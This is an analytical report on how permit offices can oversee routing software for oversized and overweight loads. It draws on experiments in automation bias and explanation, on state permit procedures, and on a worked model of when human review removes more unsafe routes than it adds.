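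Permit software also gives the reviewer a completed route, drawn as a line on a map. On a map of a whole state, an overpass with two inches to spare looks the same as one with two feet. The pilots' results suggest that reviewers would do better with a display that takes them through the few tightest structures one at a time, although this experiment did not test one.

### Where the computer helped

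Suggestions also helped in the second case, which is a good argument against an authority hiding them and letting people plan for themselves. Storms blocked a flight from Oakland to Joliet, and the southern route looked easier because the storm on that side was smaller. But that route had headwinds, while the northern one had tailwinds. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, as did nine of the ten who could request one. Four of the ten who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of those ten never opened the wind map.

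Sketching also caused trouble in the third case, where it had seemed to protect pilots from the bad suggestion. Two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another went around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. That pilot chose whichever way looked clearest at each point and never compared the whole route with one to the west.

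These mistakes mostly wasted fuel and time, whereas the bad suggestion could have put an aircraft into a thunderstorm. For an oversized load, planning by hand could be more dangerous than the pilots' results suggest. Forgetting to check a posted weight limit may send a crane over a weak bridge, while forgetting to check the wind does no harm. A longer route also takes the load past more bridges and junctions.

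The fourth case had no single right answer. A lone storm near Dallas was drifting northeast. Passing north of it saved about 2 percent of the fuel and three minutes, while passing south kept the aircraft farther from the storm. Of the 30 pilots, 17 went north, ten went south, and three kept the original route at a higher altitude. Permit reviewers may likewise disagree about whether a load should take a short route with a tight overpass or a longer one through a town. A permit office that treated every disagreement with the software as an error would count some reasonable judgements as mistakes.

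Airline dispatchers plan flights from the ground, so they are a closer match for permit staff than pilots are. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes a repeat of the experiment with 27 dispatchers. Its abstract lists the research questions, including when suggestions help or harm a dispatcher's planning, but gives no results, so the results from pilots remain the better evidence.

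Permit software makes no allowance for error in a recorded clearance, just as the pilots' tool made none for error in a forecast. Permit reviewers may find this weakness harder to notice than pilots do, because every pilot has seen a forecast turn out wrong, while a recorded clearance of 15 feet 6 inches looks certain.

### Convoys and a program that was often wrong

The pilots had to work out for themselves why the computer preferred a route, and an explanation might have helped them. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments for the US Army that tested whether explanations help. In each experiment, 60 people, mostly of student age, guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles. A program called RoboLeader proposed changes to the route, and the participant had to accept or reject each one. Over three missions, it made 12 right proposals and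 six wrong ones.

Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and a commander sent messages saying whether each hazard was still there. Participants had to combine the two to judge a proposed route. While doing this, they also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions.

A third of the participants received only the recommendation. Another third also received the reason for it. The rest received both, along with the age of the information behind the recommendation, such as one hour or six hours. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards on the current route but not on the proposed one. In the second, it showed hazards on both routes, and the explanations were longer and detailed how the program had weighed each hazard.

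These are the average numbers of mistakes per person:

| What participants received | First experiment: bad proposals accepted (of 6) | First experiment: good proposals rejected (of 12) | Second experiment: bad proposals accepted (of 6) | Second experiment: good proposals rejected (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 3.80 |
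| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.10 |

In the first experiment, participants who were given no reason for a proposal accepted more than half of the bad ones, and six of the 20 accepted all of them. When given a reason, participants accepted about two thirds fewer bad proposals on average and rejected only slightly more good ones. This is the best evidence here that an explanation can help people catch bad routes.

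But the participants had less reason to worry about mistakes than a permit reviewer would. The instructions in the first experiment told them that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original, and a proposal was wrong when the commander's messages showed that the original route was safe after all. As far as they knew, accepting a wrong proposal meant taking a needless detour, like a permit office sending a load the long way round. People might check more carefully if a mistake could bring down a bridge.

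### Why more explanation did not always help

Adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit in the first experiment. The average number of bad proposals accepted rose from 1.14 to 2.65, and the increase was probably not due to chance.

One explanation is overload. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analysed where participants looked on the screen. They concluded that people given only the recommendation were probably complacent, while those given the most explanation had more likely struggled to take it in.

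The other measurements from the experiment do not fit this explanation well. Participants who received the age of the information did not report a higher overall workload than the others. They reported less time pressure than those who received the reason alone, and scored higher on questions about their surroundings. Confusion seems at least as likely an explanation. Nobody had told them what to do with the age of a report, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it may have seemed ambiguous. A six-hour-old report of a roadblock might be out of date, or the roadblock might still be there.

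The same could happen with a date beside a bridge clearance. A reviewer can't tell from "Measured March 2021" whether to approve the load. The date would be more useful with an instruction to call the district office if crews have added asphalt since the measurement and the load has less than six inches to spare.

In the second experiment, the reason made no significant difference to how many bad proposals people accepted. The fuller map had already prevented most of these mistakes, as even participants who received only the recommendation accepted an average of one bad proposal, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment.

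They also became much more likely to reject good proposals, and the extra mistakes outweighed the improvement. Among participants who received a reason, the average number of correct decisions fell from nearly 16 out of 18 in the first experiment to just over 13 in the second. In a dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) found that participants given more information about the surroundings rejected more proposals, whatever the level of explanation. The fuller map seems to have made people more willing to reject proposals but no better at telling good ones from bad.

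This trade-off matters more in a permit office, where bad routes should be much rarer. Suppose the software is wrong about two of 1,000 referred applications, and reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as the participants who received a reason. At the first experiment's rates, they would catch about 1.6 of the two bad routes and wrongly refuse about 90 good ones. At the second experiment's rates, they would catch about 1.7 and wrongly refuse about 315. That is about 225 more good applications refused, for less than a tenth of an extra bad route caught.

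Permit reviewers would probably refuse fewer good routes than the convoy participants did, and miss more of the bad ones. A program that is wrong a third of the time gives people constant reminders to check it, whereas a permit reviewer might see only sound routes for weeks. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

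Participants' opinion of RoboLeader was a poor guide to how well they supervised it. In the first experiment, those who received only the reason caught the most bad proposals but gave the program the lowest trust score, 54 out of 84. Those who also received the age of the information gave it 62. A manager therefore can't judge whether permit staff are checking the software by asking them how much they trust it.

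### Distrust does not repair a bad plan

Too much trust is dangerous, but suspicion alone is not enough, because a reviewer who distrusts a route still has to find the fault and then a better route. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, gave this kind of task to 247 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

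Participants assigned trucks to delivery regions to earn the most revenue. A long-haul truck could cover up to three neighbouring regions and a short-haul truck up to two. In each of four scenarios, a simulated program proposed a plan that scored 100, 80, 60 or 40 percent of the best possible total. Participants had a map and a table of revenues, and could change the plan before submitting it. A novice who checked carefully should have been able to spot the weaker plans.

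People noticed bad plans at least to some extent, since they trusted the program more when its plan was perfect than when it scored 40 percent. But their final plans were significantly worse whenever they started from an imperfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the program's plan, meaning they stayed too close to the first answer they saw.

The experiment cannot establish this on its own. Someone who approved a perfect plan without reading it would get full marks, so the comparison is biased towards the perfect plan. Frame and colleagues describe no group that worked without a suggestion, so the results cannot show whether a bad plan left people worse off than a blank map would have.

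The quality of the program's plan accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in participants' scores in the first two scenarios and had no significant effect in the last two. If participants had mostly approved the program's plans, their scores would have followed the program's much more closely. They seem to have changed good plans as well as bad ones.

Average scores were between 72.5 and 76.9 percent in each scenario. If the experiment scored people and programs on the same scale, and the four levels of accuracy came up equally often, someone who approved everything without checking would have averaged 70 percent, and checking would have added only about five points. Checking could also gain a permit office little if its reviewers fix some bad routes but spoil some good ones, and the office would not notice if it counted only the fixes.

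Frame and colleagues also compared ways of explaining how the program worked. Participants rated a written description easiest to understand and a flowchart hardest. These ratings are useful to someone designing a screen, but an explanation that people find clear may not help them catch a bad plan. The convoy experiments are better evidence on that point because they counted mistakes.

### Whether some people are better at it

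In Frame's experiment, people who said they knew a lot about route planning or were familiar with algorithms trusted the program more and produced worse plans. This suggests that a permit office should not choose reviewers by asking how expert they are. It does not show that expertise is harmful, because people rated themselves and some may have exaggerated. Among the airline pilots, performance had no apparent connection with the amount or type of flying experience.

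A questionnaire on complacency did not reliably predict performance either. In the second convoy experiment, people who scored as more prone to complacency made fewer correct decisions about routes, but in the first, scores did not predict how many bad proposals people rejected.

Kahn and colleagues found more encouraging results at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants tried to identify a military target in a hypothetical scenario, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. This let the researchers measure both automation bias and the opposite tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust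 in the algorithm was better calibrated.

Cadets may have done better because they study military technology and decision-making, including the use of AI, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the data on the public came from an earlier survey, so some of the difference could reflect who volunteered or how familiar people had become with AI in the meantime. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show whether anybody stays alert through a whole day of applications, as a permit reviewer must.

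*Leading the Convoy* compared how 126 undergraduates and 29 members of military special operations units chose a convoy route when a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. The soldiers were significantly more likely to choose a route that neither had recommended. They were also less likely to follow the automated tool, but that difference could easily have been chance. The soldiers were twice as old as the students on average, so age may explain part of the result. More importantly, the experiment measured whose advice people followed, so it doesn't show whether the soldiers were better at avoiding bad routes.

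Rejecting a machine's correct output can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the *USS Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. On a much smaller scale, a permit reviewer who doesn't trust a sound route may replace it with one that passes under a lower bridge. Refusing the permit would at least keep the load off the road.

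### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If the software's suggestion changes how reviewers look at the map, one possible remedy is to hide it until they have read the application and decided what a safe route needs.

The pilots' results provide some support for this. In the third case, nine of the ten who drew their own routes avoided the poor one, compared with six of the ten who saw the suggestion automatically. Many pilots in both groups worked out alternatives, so it may matter whether they started from an empty map or had already seen the suggested route.

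But the sketching pilots tested only half of the remedy, because they never saw a suggestion afterwards. They had no ready-made route to fall back on when their first idea had a fault, whereas a reviewer who judges first has one as soon as they open the recommendation. If reviewers did as well as the pilots, 90 percent would start with a reasonable route. If more than a third of them then switched to the bad suggestion, the remedy would do worse than showing the suggestion from the start (0.9 × ⅔ = 0.6).

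Some of the specialists did switch in the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Everyone in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues also made a first judgement before receiving advice, and the public still did worse than the cadets. A first judgement therefore does not protect everybody. We cannot tell from either experiment how much it helps, because neither included a comparison with people who saw the advice first.

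The full remedy, planning an entire route by hand, would also take a long time, and the reviewer might overlook something the software would have caught, as some of the sketching pilots did with the wind. It would be more practical for the reviewer to make a shorter judgement before opening the software's route, writing down which roads they would avoid with this load this week and where they expect the tightest clearance.

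In the asphalt example, a reviewer who had read the maintenance crew's email would list the overpass before seeing a map that marked it as clear. If the software's route went under it, the reviewer would have a written disagreement to settle. This would not help with a hazard the reviewer had never heard of. Reviewers with a long queue might also start writing the same two roads on every form.

Layton and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the computer shows the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south, and the person has to choose. For permits, the software could show two or three routes side by side with the smallest clearance on each. The reviewer would have to look at the clearances to choose, and would be less likely to accept a route by default. Layton and colleagues did not test the idea, and they warn that people might still fixate on the routes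 offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

A permit office could compare these approaches with its own staff by choosing at random, for each seeded case, whether reviewers see the software's route immediately or write down their own view first. If reviewers now catch 60 percent of the faults and the office hopes to reach 80 percent, it would need about 80 seeded cases for each approach to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. It would also need to include sound routes and count how many of them reviewers refuse, because an approach that only made reviewers more suspicious could also catch more faults.

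## Exceptions and the authority to override

In the route experiments, people judged every route that the computer proposed. A permit office rarely has enough staff for that, so its staff review only the exceptions and can overrule the software. This protects a bridge only if the dangerous cases reach a reviewer and the reviewer's decisions make them safer.

States differ widely in the share of permits that staff review. The National Cooperative Highway Research Program's *Advances in State DOT Superload Permit Processes and Practices* (2014) compares 18 states. In 2012, Ohio's structural engineers reviewed 1,026 of its 268,491 permits, or 0.4 percent, while Virginia's reviewed 8,714 of 94,654, or 9 percent. *Intelligent Bridge Analysis Software Enhances Illinois DOT OS/OW Vehicle Permitting System*, a Transport Topics article sponsored by the software's vendor, reports that Illinois now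 issues 99.2 percent of its permits automatically, up from 74 percent. If Illinois still issues about 213,000 permits a year, as it did in 2013, staff handle around 1,700 of them.

### One superload in Massachusetts

MassDOT's *Special Permit Vehicle Analysis Guidelines* (2025) set out how the Massachusetts transport department handles a superload. For 11 Interstates, or parts of them, the department's Bridge Section first analyses the bridges as a service to applicants. For other roads, the applicant first hires a consultant engineer registered in the state.

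The consultant collects the construction drawings, inspection reports and earlier load ratings, then visits the bridges to check them against these records. If a beam has rusted more than the reports show, the consultant must tell the State Bridge Engineer and measure the loss instead of assuming a figure. If a bridge has no drawings, the consultant has to find out what it consists of, by testing samples if necessary. The consultant may not assume that the bridge is strong enough, although routing software can be set to do so.

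The engineer then rates every bridge on the route for the vehicle's actual axle weights and spacing. Like routing software, the engineer compares each bridge's spare strength with the vehicle's effect on it, but the engineer can change how the vehicle crosses as well as where. Moving trucks bounce, so engineers add an allowance for impact. MassDOT lets them reduce it to 10 percent if the truck crosses at 5 mph or less and the road surface is in fair condition or better.

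As an invented example, suppose that a bridge has 1,000 units of strength to spare, the vehicle uses 800 when standing still, and the normal impact allowance is 30 percent. At normal speed the rating is

1,000 ÷ (800 × 1.30) = 0.96,

so the vehicle may not cross. At a crawl it is

1,000 ÷ (800 × 1.10) = 1.14,

and it may. The engineer can also keep other traffic off the bridge, specify a lane, ask for more wheels to spread the weight, or have the carrier lay a temporary structure over the bridge. If the main beams are in poor condition, the route should avoid the bridge where possible.

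Engineers in another state might decide differently. Michigan told NCHRP that it may ignore impact altogether for escorted vehicles moving at less than 5 mph. A vehicle that used 950 units would rate 1.05 and pass without impact, but with the 10 percent impact allowance that Massachusetts keeps, it would rate 0.96 and fail.

The consultant stamps and signs a report that lists each bridge in order of travel, with its rating and any restrictions, and describes the roadworks along the route. The people who performed and checked each calculation initial it. The report goes to the department's Bridge Load Ratings and Overloads Engineer, with a copy of the cover letter to the State Bridge Engineer and the Permits Manager. After reviewing the report, the department's engineers send recommendations to the Permits Manager, who makes the final decision.

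None of these signatures covers the whole trip. On the Interstates it analyses, the Bridge Section vouches only for the strength of the bridges, and the applicant has to check the clearances, roadworks, pavement and utilities before the move. The section does not analyse or review bridges owned by others, such as railways, but only those that belong to the department or the state's cities and towns. Every engineer could therefore review a superload properly, and it could still hit an overpass because a contractor had added three inches of asphalt to the road beneath it.

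In some states, a second agency has a veto. Virginia's motor vehicle department issues the permits, but under *24 Va. Admin. Code § 20-82-70* the transport department must first approve any independent bridge analysis. The transport department's decision is final. It can also require inspections before and after the trip, along with a bond large enough to pay for major repairs.

Texas divides the work similarly. According to TxDOT's *Routing and Permits*, the motor vehicle department issues a permit only after a district permit officer has reviewed it. This must refer to applications that staff handle, since Texas also issues permits automatically. An officer who doubts the bridge records should check the original plans or visit the site. District inspectors sometimes examine a bridge before and after a heavy load crosses. The manual also recommends listening to some bridges during the crossing,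 because the sounds can reveal a broken connection.

Not every load needs a new engineering analysis. Under the Idaho Administrative Code's *Overweight Permits Requiring Bridge Analysis*, the state can waive the analysis if it has already analyzed enough similar loads on the same bridges. Indiana's bridge engineers can approve a superload in advance for repeated trips with the same configuration and route, according to J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guides.

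Texas was stricter about a shipment of wind-farm poles that took 6,000 loads. *Accommodating Oversize and Overweight Loads* (Middleton, Li and colleagues, 2012) reports a hauliers' association's complaint that the state had required a separate route inspection for each load. Repeat inspections are useful, even if one per load sounds excessive, because a clearance can change between the first load and the last. A bridge's strength usually changes slowly, so a state could reasonably reuse the strength calculation and still ask for a new route inspection every few weeks.

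### When a road closes during the trip

Suppose a crash closes the highway ahead of a load that has already left. The driver has a valid permit for a road he can't use. Other traffic follows the detour signs, but nobody has checked whether the detour can take this load. A police officer directing everyone onto a side road probably doesn't know what the bridges there can carry.

Half of the states in the NCHRP survey did not let permitted vehicles leave the approved route. Indiana normally made an exception only if an emergency had shut the highway, and the driver had to contact the permit office before taking a detour. Alabama would amend the permit if the load passed a new bridge analysis. Louisiana sent requests for route changes to its bridge engineers, and New York required a new permit. These answers are more than ten years old, so some of the rules have probably changed.

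Texas moved decisions about new routes from the districts to the central office. An escort driver told Middleton and colleagues that he had once been able to arrange a new route with the local district, but the carrier now had to request a new permit from Austin. A central office can check the whole route and keep one record of it. But the district is more likely to know that a crew dug up the proposed detour that morning, and the central office may miss this if it doesn't call the district before answering.

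Drivers also leave the route for ordinary reasons, such as fuel or a place to sleep. Illinois let them travel up to a mile from a state route if they crossed no structures, so nobody had to analyse a bridge. A driver can follow that rule without phoning anyone, although as worded it does not cover low bridges or overhead wires. South Dakota let loads leave the route to refuel or stop overnight and did not analyse the bridges they crossed.

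The accounts from Texas conflict. The escort driver thought that a load could go about two miles off its route without a new permit. Two years later, Texas told NCHRP that vehicles must follow the designated route and that police could cite those that did not. The rule may have changed, or the driver may have been wrong. If he was wrong after 16 years in the business, other drivers could easily be wrong too.

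Detours onto local roads are the most dangerous, because the software has the least data on those roads. Iowa State University found that Iowa had no timely way to report closures on its county and city roads, and that few bridges on those roads had the data that the state's load-rating software needed. So even a permit officer who answers the phone at once may be unable to check the detour.

### Unsafe loads that look routine

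All of these procedures start with somebody noticing that a case is unusual. If a carrier declares a load as 14 feet high when it is really 14 feet 9 inches, or the record for a bridge gives a clearance of 16 feet 2 inches when it is really 14 feet 2 inches, the software treats the case as ordinary and it never reaches a reviewer. The disagreement about reserving people for exceptions is mainly about such cases. Supporters assume that most of the dangerous cases look difficult, while sceptics think that many of them look easy.

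Evidence about false declarations favours the sceptics. Middleton and colleagues describe a special investigation in Slovenia in which officials found violations in more than half of the permitted oversized vehicles they checked before departure, and in 70 percent of those they checked on the road. Of the vehicles checked before departure, 47 percent were overweight. The officials may have picked suspicious vehicles, and some violations were probably trivial. But even if the true rate were a tenth as high, false declarations would greatly outnumber superloads in a state like Ohio.

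Carriers can also save money by understating the size of a load. The Texas escort driver said that some carriers did this to avoid paying for an escort. Illinois and Indiana told NCHRP that customers were responsible for entering correct information, which police would check if they stopped the truck. Maine normally held vehicles to the lower of the two standard bridge limits, which is meant for regular use, and allowed the higher one only if it had great confidence in the declared weights.

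Errors in clearance records are just as hard to spot. TxDOT's *Oversize Permits* explains that these loads are usually routed using clearances in the bridge inspection database, normally without a structural evaluation.

A retired shipper in Houston considered mid-sized loads the riskiest. He told Middleton and colleagues that loads above 254,300 lb were low-risk because people scrutinised their routes mile by mile, and that accidents and claims usually involved loads above the legal limits but below about 15 feet wide and 16 feet tall. Software now approves roughly these loads. His experience deserves some weight, but he gave no accident rates, and mid-sized loads are so much more common that they would account for most accidents even if each trip were no more dangerous.

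Size is therefore a poor choice as the only reason to refer a case. The alternatives catch different faults, as the load that hit the Skagit River Bridge illustrates:

| Reason for referral | What it catches best | What it misses | The Skagit load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or weight | Loads with few suitable roads or bridges | False declarations and wrong bridge records | Referred with a 15 ft height limit, but not with a 16 ft one |
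| Less than 6 inches of clearance to spare | Small measuring errors and thin layers of new asphalt | Large errors that make the gap look generous | Referred on the bridge's minimum clearance, but not on its maximum |
| Old data | Clearances from before the last resurfacing | New measurements with typing errors, and roadworks that nobody reported | Depends on the age limit |
| Recent strikes | Bridges where earlier precautions failed | The first strike, and strikes that nobody reported | Referred, because a load had damaged the bridge six months earlier |
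| Random selection | Any fault, including kinds that nobody expected | Most individual faults, unless the sample is large | One chance in 20, with a 5 percent sample |

A small margin is a sensible reason for referral because most measuring errors are small. But it would miss the 16-foot-2-inch typing error above, since a load 15 feet 2 inches high would seem to have a foot to spare. Old data alone is a weak reason, because many old clearances are still correct and reviewers would waste time on them. The two reasons work better together, so an office could refer any load with less than six inches to spare under a bridge where crews have resurfaced the road since the last measurement. Software can easily compare those dates if somebody records the resurfacing.

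A vehicle's design can also lead to a bridge analysis. Kentucky automatically sends every trailer with trunnion axles for this analysis, according to J. J. Keller (2025). These axles carry a row of wheels across the full width of the trailer.

Random selection is mainly useful for measuring how often apparently routine permits are wrong. If 20 of 10,000 permits have unsafe routes, a 5 percent sample would contain one of them on average, and would miss all 20 about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The check must also include measuring the load and the bridge clearance, because an official who only rereads the application and the bridge database will miss the false height and the wrong clearance again. Slovenia has since begun to weigh and photograph vehicles on the road and compare the results with their permits, which deals with false declarations but not with bad bridge records.

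### Refusing, amending, suspending and stopping

A person who finds a problem can refuse or amend the permit before it is issued, or suspend it afterwards. If the truck is already moving, somebody has to stop it. Different people hold these powers, and most have reasons not to use them.

**Refusal** is up to the office that issues the permit, or to an agency with a veto, as in Virginia. Targets for processing time discourage it. Kentucky takes 10 to 12 working days to process a superload application. If a state set that as its target and a reviewer asked for a new clearance measurement on day nine, the permit would probably be late, and the delay would count against the reviewer. Approving the application would count as a success unless the load hit something. The office could remove this pressure by not counting the time a reviewer spends waiting for a measurement. It could also ask for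 a one-line reason for every decision, so that approving is no less work than refusing.

Reviewers also face complaints from carriers they refuse but get no credit for the collisions they prevent. This is a good reason to give the final decision to someone who does not handle the carrier's account, as Virginia does for bridge analysis.

**Amending a permit** is harder after it has been issued. Alabama and California told NCHRP that they allowed unlimited revisions before issue. After issue, Washington and Wisconsin allowed no change of route, South Dakota allowed one free amendment, and Ohio charged for each change to the route, vehicle or load. Fees and waiting times discourage carriers from correcting their own mistakes. A driver who finds that the loaded trailer is three inches taller than the permit allows can report this, pay and wait, or say nothing and leave. If the permit office wants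 drivers to report such errors, it should make correcting them free and fast.

Drivers may know that a route is bad but have no power to change it. One driver who hauled heavy equipment told Middleton and colleagues that the Texas permit office sometimes sent him through narrow construction zones even though he knew of better roads.

**Suspension** withdraws an issued permit until somebody resolves a problem. The issuing office is best placed to use this power because its software can match a new restriction to the permits it affects. But a truck with a suspended permit keeps moving until someone reaches the driver, which is difficult if the permit office is closed or the driver is not answering the phone. A supervisor may also hesitate to suspend 40 permits based on one unconfirmed report about a bridge. A short automatic hold that ends when the district confirms or withdraws the report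 would make that decision easier.

**Stopping a moving load** is mainly a police power, although the driver can always pull over and the escort driver can ask him to. A Texas police sergeant told Middleton and colleagues that each truck enforcement officer carries four wheel scales, so weighing an axle with 12 tyres takes three officers' scales. The officers may need hours to reach the truck and complete the check. They usually judge the weight by eye instead, looking for signs such as bulging tyres. One escort driver said that in 16 years the police had stopped only two or three of his loads, and had barely glanced at the permits.

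A house mover, by contrast, complained that the police should check permits by radio and wait until the load was off the road before dealing with any discrepancy, because stopping a house on a highway blocks traffic. Waiting is reasonable if the permit has the wrong date, but dangerous if the load is taller than the permit allows and the next overpass is two miles away. The officer therefore needs to know what lies between the truck and the next place to park.

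The escort driver wanted the authority to stop a load from leaving if it was larger than its permit allowed. He is well placed to do this because he can see and measure the load before departure, and holding a parked truck inconveniences nobody else. But escort firms depend on carriers for work, and a firm that held up loads might not get hired again. The authority would be more useful if escorts had to report loads that exceed their permits to the state, because carriers could then not avoid a report by choosing a more lenient escort.

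### What happens after people override a route

The authority to override is useful only if people use it well. Research on this has mostly studied delivery companies and ordinary drivers, and it measures money and time.

Loske and Klumpp (2021), in *Human-AI collaboration in route planning*, studied depots that supply shops in Germany. They used data envelopment analysis, which scores each depot against the best performers by comparing what it achieves with the resources it uses. The two depots that made full use of AI-based routing were more efficient. This is some evidence against overriding good software to save money, but with two depots it is hard to separate the effect of the software from that of good management. The study compared whole depots, so it cannot show whether any particular override was a mistake. The scores also depended on whose priorities the model used. Sales managers'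 views outweighed those of logistics managers, and bridge engineers would have had different priorities from both.

*Intelligent and efficient?* (Loske and Klumpp, 2021) compared three groups among 90 professional truck drivers. One group had no assistance systems, another had systems they could turn off, and the third had systems they could not turn off. The drivers who could turn the systems off were the most efficient. Those who could not turn them off used them more but also overrode the cruise control by braking or accelerating hard, which burned more diesel.

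So drivers still overrode the system after the off switch was removed, but in a more expensive way. Something similar could happen with permits if drivers have to wait until Monday for an official route change, because some will choose their own detour.

The study is weaker evidence about route planning than its publicity suggests. The University of Göttingen's press release *Artificial intelligence as a co-driver* (2021) describes the third group as relying exclusively on fully automated decisions, although these drivers still overrode the cruise control. The systems included navigation, cruise control and automatic gear changes, and the extra diesel came from how people drove rather than where they went. The release does report that the drivers with a choice deviated least often from the best route.

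*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended* (2019) studied drivers who left the routes that their navigation apps recommended. Some knew about conditions that the app did not, and one objected to a detour through small residential roads that led back to the road he was already on. Travel time rose by an average of 0.13 minutes (standard deviation 8.72) in 25 cases with one deviation, and by an average of 1.07 minutes in 45 cases with up to four. The paper treats this as a sign that more deviations can make a trip slower, but the spread is too wide to support that. For a single deviation, the true average could be between about three and a half minutes saved and nearly four minutes lost.

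None of the drivers thought their deviations had made the trip longer, though some must have lost several minutes. A permit office should therefore be wary of asking reviewers whether their overrides worked.

Research on parcel delivery explains why the cost of an override can be a misleading measure of whether it was right. *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) argues that experienced drivers know things about an area that are hard to program, but that leaving the planned route could increase fuel use and delivery time. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) adds that a driver or planner might defend a slower route as safer or easier. A study that measures only costs will count that choice as a mistake even if the driver is right. It will also count it as a success when a permit reviewer saves a carrier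 20 miles by using a county road with a weak bridge.

Overrides can also improve later routes. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) describes a log haulage operation where planners spent one to two hours a day adjusting computed routes to fit informal rules missing from the software. A new system is retrained weekly on these edits so that planners have less to correct.

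A reviewer who keeps moving loads away from one bridge may know something that belongs in the permit office's database, but the office should not let software learn directly from reviewers' changes. If a reviewer wrongly believes that a county bridge is strong, the software would apply that mistake to every similar load. An engineer can instead look into repeated overrides and add a restriction if the bridge needs one.

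None of these studies counted collisions or damaged bridges, so they don't show whether overrides make oversized loads safer. To find out, an office could record the tightest clearance and lowest bridge rating on both the original and replacement routes, along with the difference in miles. It could then assess safety separately from distance, though it would still need to check some of the records against the actual roads.

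### When review does more good than harm

Even without that evidence, we can work out how good the reviewers need to be. In a hypothetical office that issues 10,000 permits, 20 have unsafe routes. A reviewer who checks every permit and catches half of the unsafe ones removes 10.

The reviewer also changes 2 percent of the 9,980 sound routes, or about 200, perhaps because a junction looks tight or the reviewer habitually prefers another road. If 5 percent of the new routes are unsafe, the reviewer has added about 10 unsafe routes. The office again has 20 unsafe routes, after paying for 10,000 reviews and sending 190 loads on different routes for no safety benefit.

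In general, review reduces the number of unsafe routes only if

*c* × *U* > *r* × *q* × *S*,

where *U* is the number of unsafe routes and *S* the number of sound ones before review, *c* is the share of unsafe routes that the reviewer catches, *r* is the share of sound routes that the reviewer changes, and *q* is the share of those changes that turn out unsafe. The formula assumes that the reviewer refuses the unsafe routes or replaces them with safe ones. If 5 percent of the replacements were also unsafe, the reviewer would remove only 9.5 routes instead of 10. It also counts all unsafe routes equally, so an office that worries more about collapses than about dented beams should multiply each side by the average harm.

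Better software makes this condition harder to meet. If an upgrade reduces the unsafe routes from 20 to 10 and the reviewer's habits stay the same, the reviewer removes five of them and adds about 10 others, leaving about 15. Review that was useful with the old system could therefore become harmful with the new one.

The office can improve the result without finding better reviewers. It can run every changed route through the software again before issuing the permit. Suppose this catches four fifths of the unsafe changes. It can also limit review to permits with warning signs such as small margins or old data. Suppose 1,000 permits have these signs, including 15 of the 20 unsafe ones.

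| Arrangement | Unsafe routes removed | Unsafe routes added | Unsafe routes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Review all 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Review all, with software checking the changes | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Review 1,000 selected cases | 7.5 | 1 | 13.5 |
| Review 1,000, with software checking the changes | 7.5 | 0.2 | 12.7 |

Reviewing only the tenth of permits that have warnings gives nearly the same result as reviewing all of them with the software check, as long as the warnings are reliable. If the warnings caught only two of the 20 unsafe routes, the reviewer would remove one unsafe route and introduce one, or an average of 0.2 with the software check. The software check also uses the same records as the first check, so it would approve a change that sent a load under a bridge whose clearance was recorded wrongly.

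If reviewers could only refuse applications, they could not add unsafe routes, but in the original example they would refuse about 200 sound applications to stop 10 unsafe ones. Some carriers with sound applications would lose work, and a few might travel without a permit on a route that nobody had checked.

An office can find *r* from its own records by having engineers judge which of the routes that reviewers changed were originally sound. It can estimate *q* by having a second engineer check the replacements without knowing who chose them. With 200 changes a year, the second engineer would check about four a week.

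## Training, staffing and testing supervisors

Human review makes oversized loads safer only if reviewers catch enough bad routes and leave enough good ones alone. A permit office can try to improve both through training and the way it organises the work. To find out whether this has helped, it has to test reviewers on routes it already knows are good or bad.

### What a permit supervisor needs to know

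A supervisor needs to know enough about loads to question an application. The form asks for the height on level ground, for example, but the middle of a long load sits higher above the road when the trailer crosses a dip, because the axles at each end hold it up. For axle groups *L* feet apart in a dip with a radius of *R* feet, the extra height is roughly

*L*² ÷ 8*R*.

If a load's axle groups are 80 feet apart and it crosses a dip with a radius of 3,000 feet, which is possible on a slow local road, the middle of the load sits about 3.2 inches higher above the bottom of the dip than it would above a flat road. If an overpass crosses there, a 4-inch clearance buffer leaves only about 0.8 inches for mistakes.

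Declared weights deserve similar suspicion. Seven axles at exactly 20,000 lb each are probably a guess, because real scale readings rarely come out equal.

The supervisor does not have to rate bridges, but someone who knows little about bridges may not notice when a question is beyond them, so the office needs a written rule for when to call an engineer. The rule could cover bridges with no rating or a rating just above 1, unusual axle layouts, recent damage, and any approval that depends on the truck crossing very slowly.

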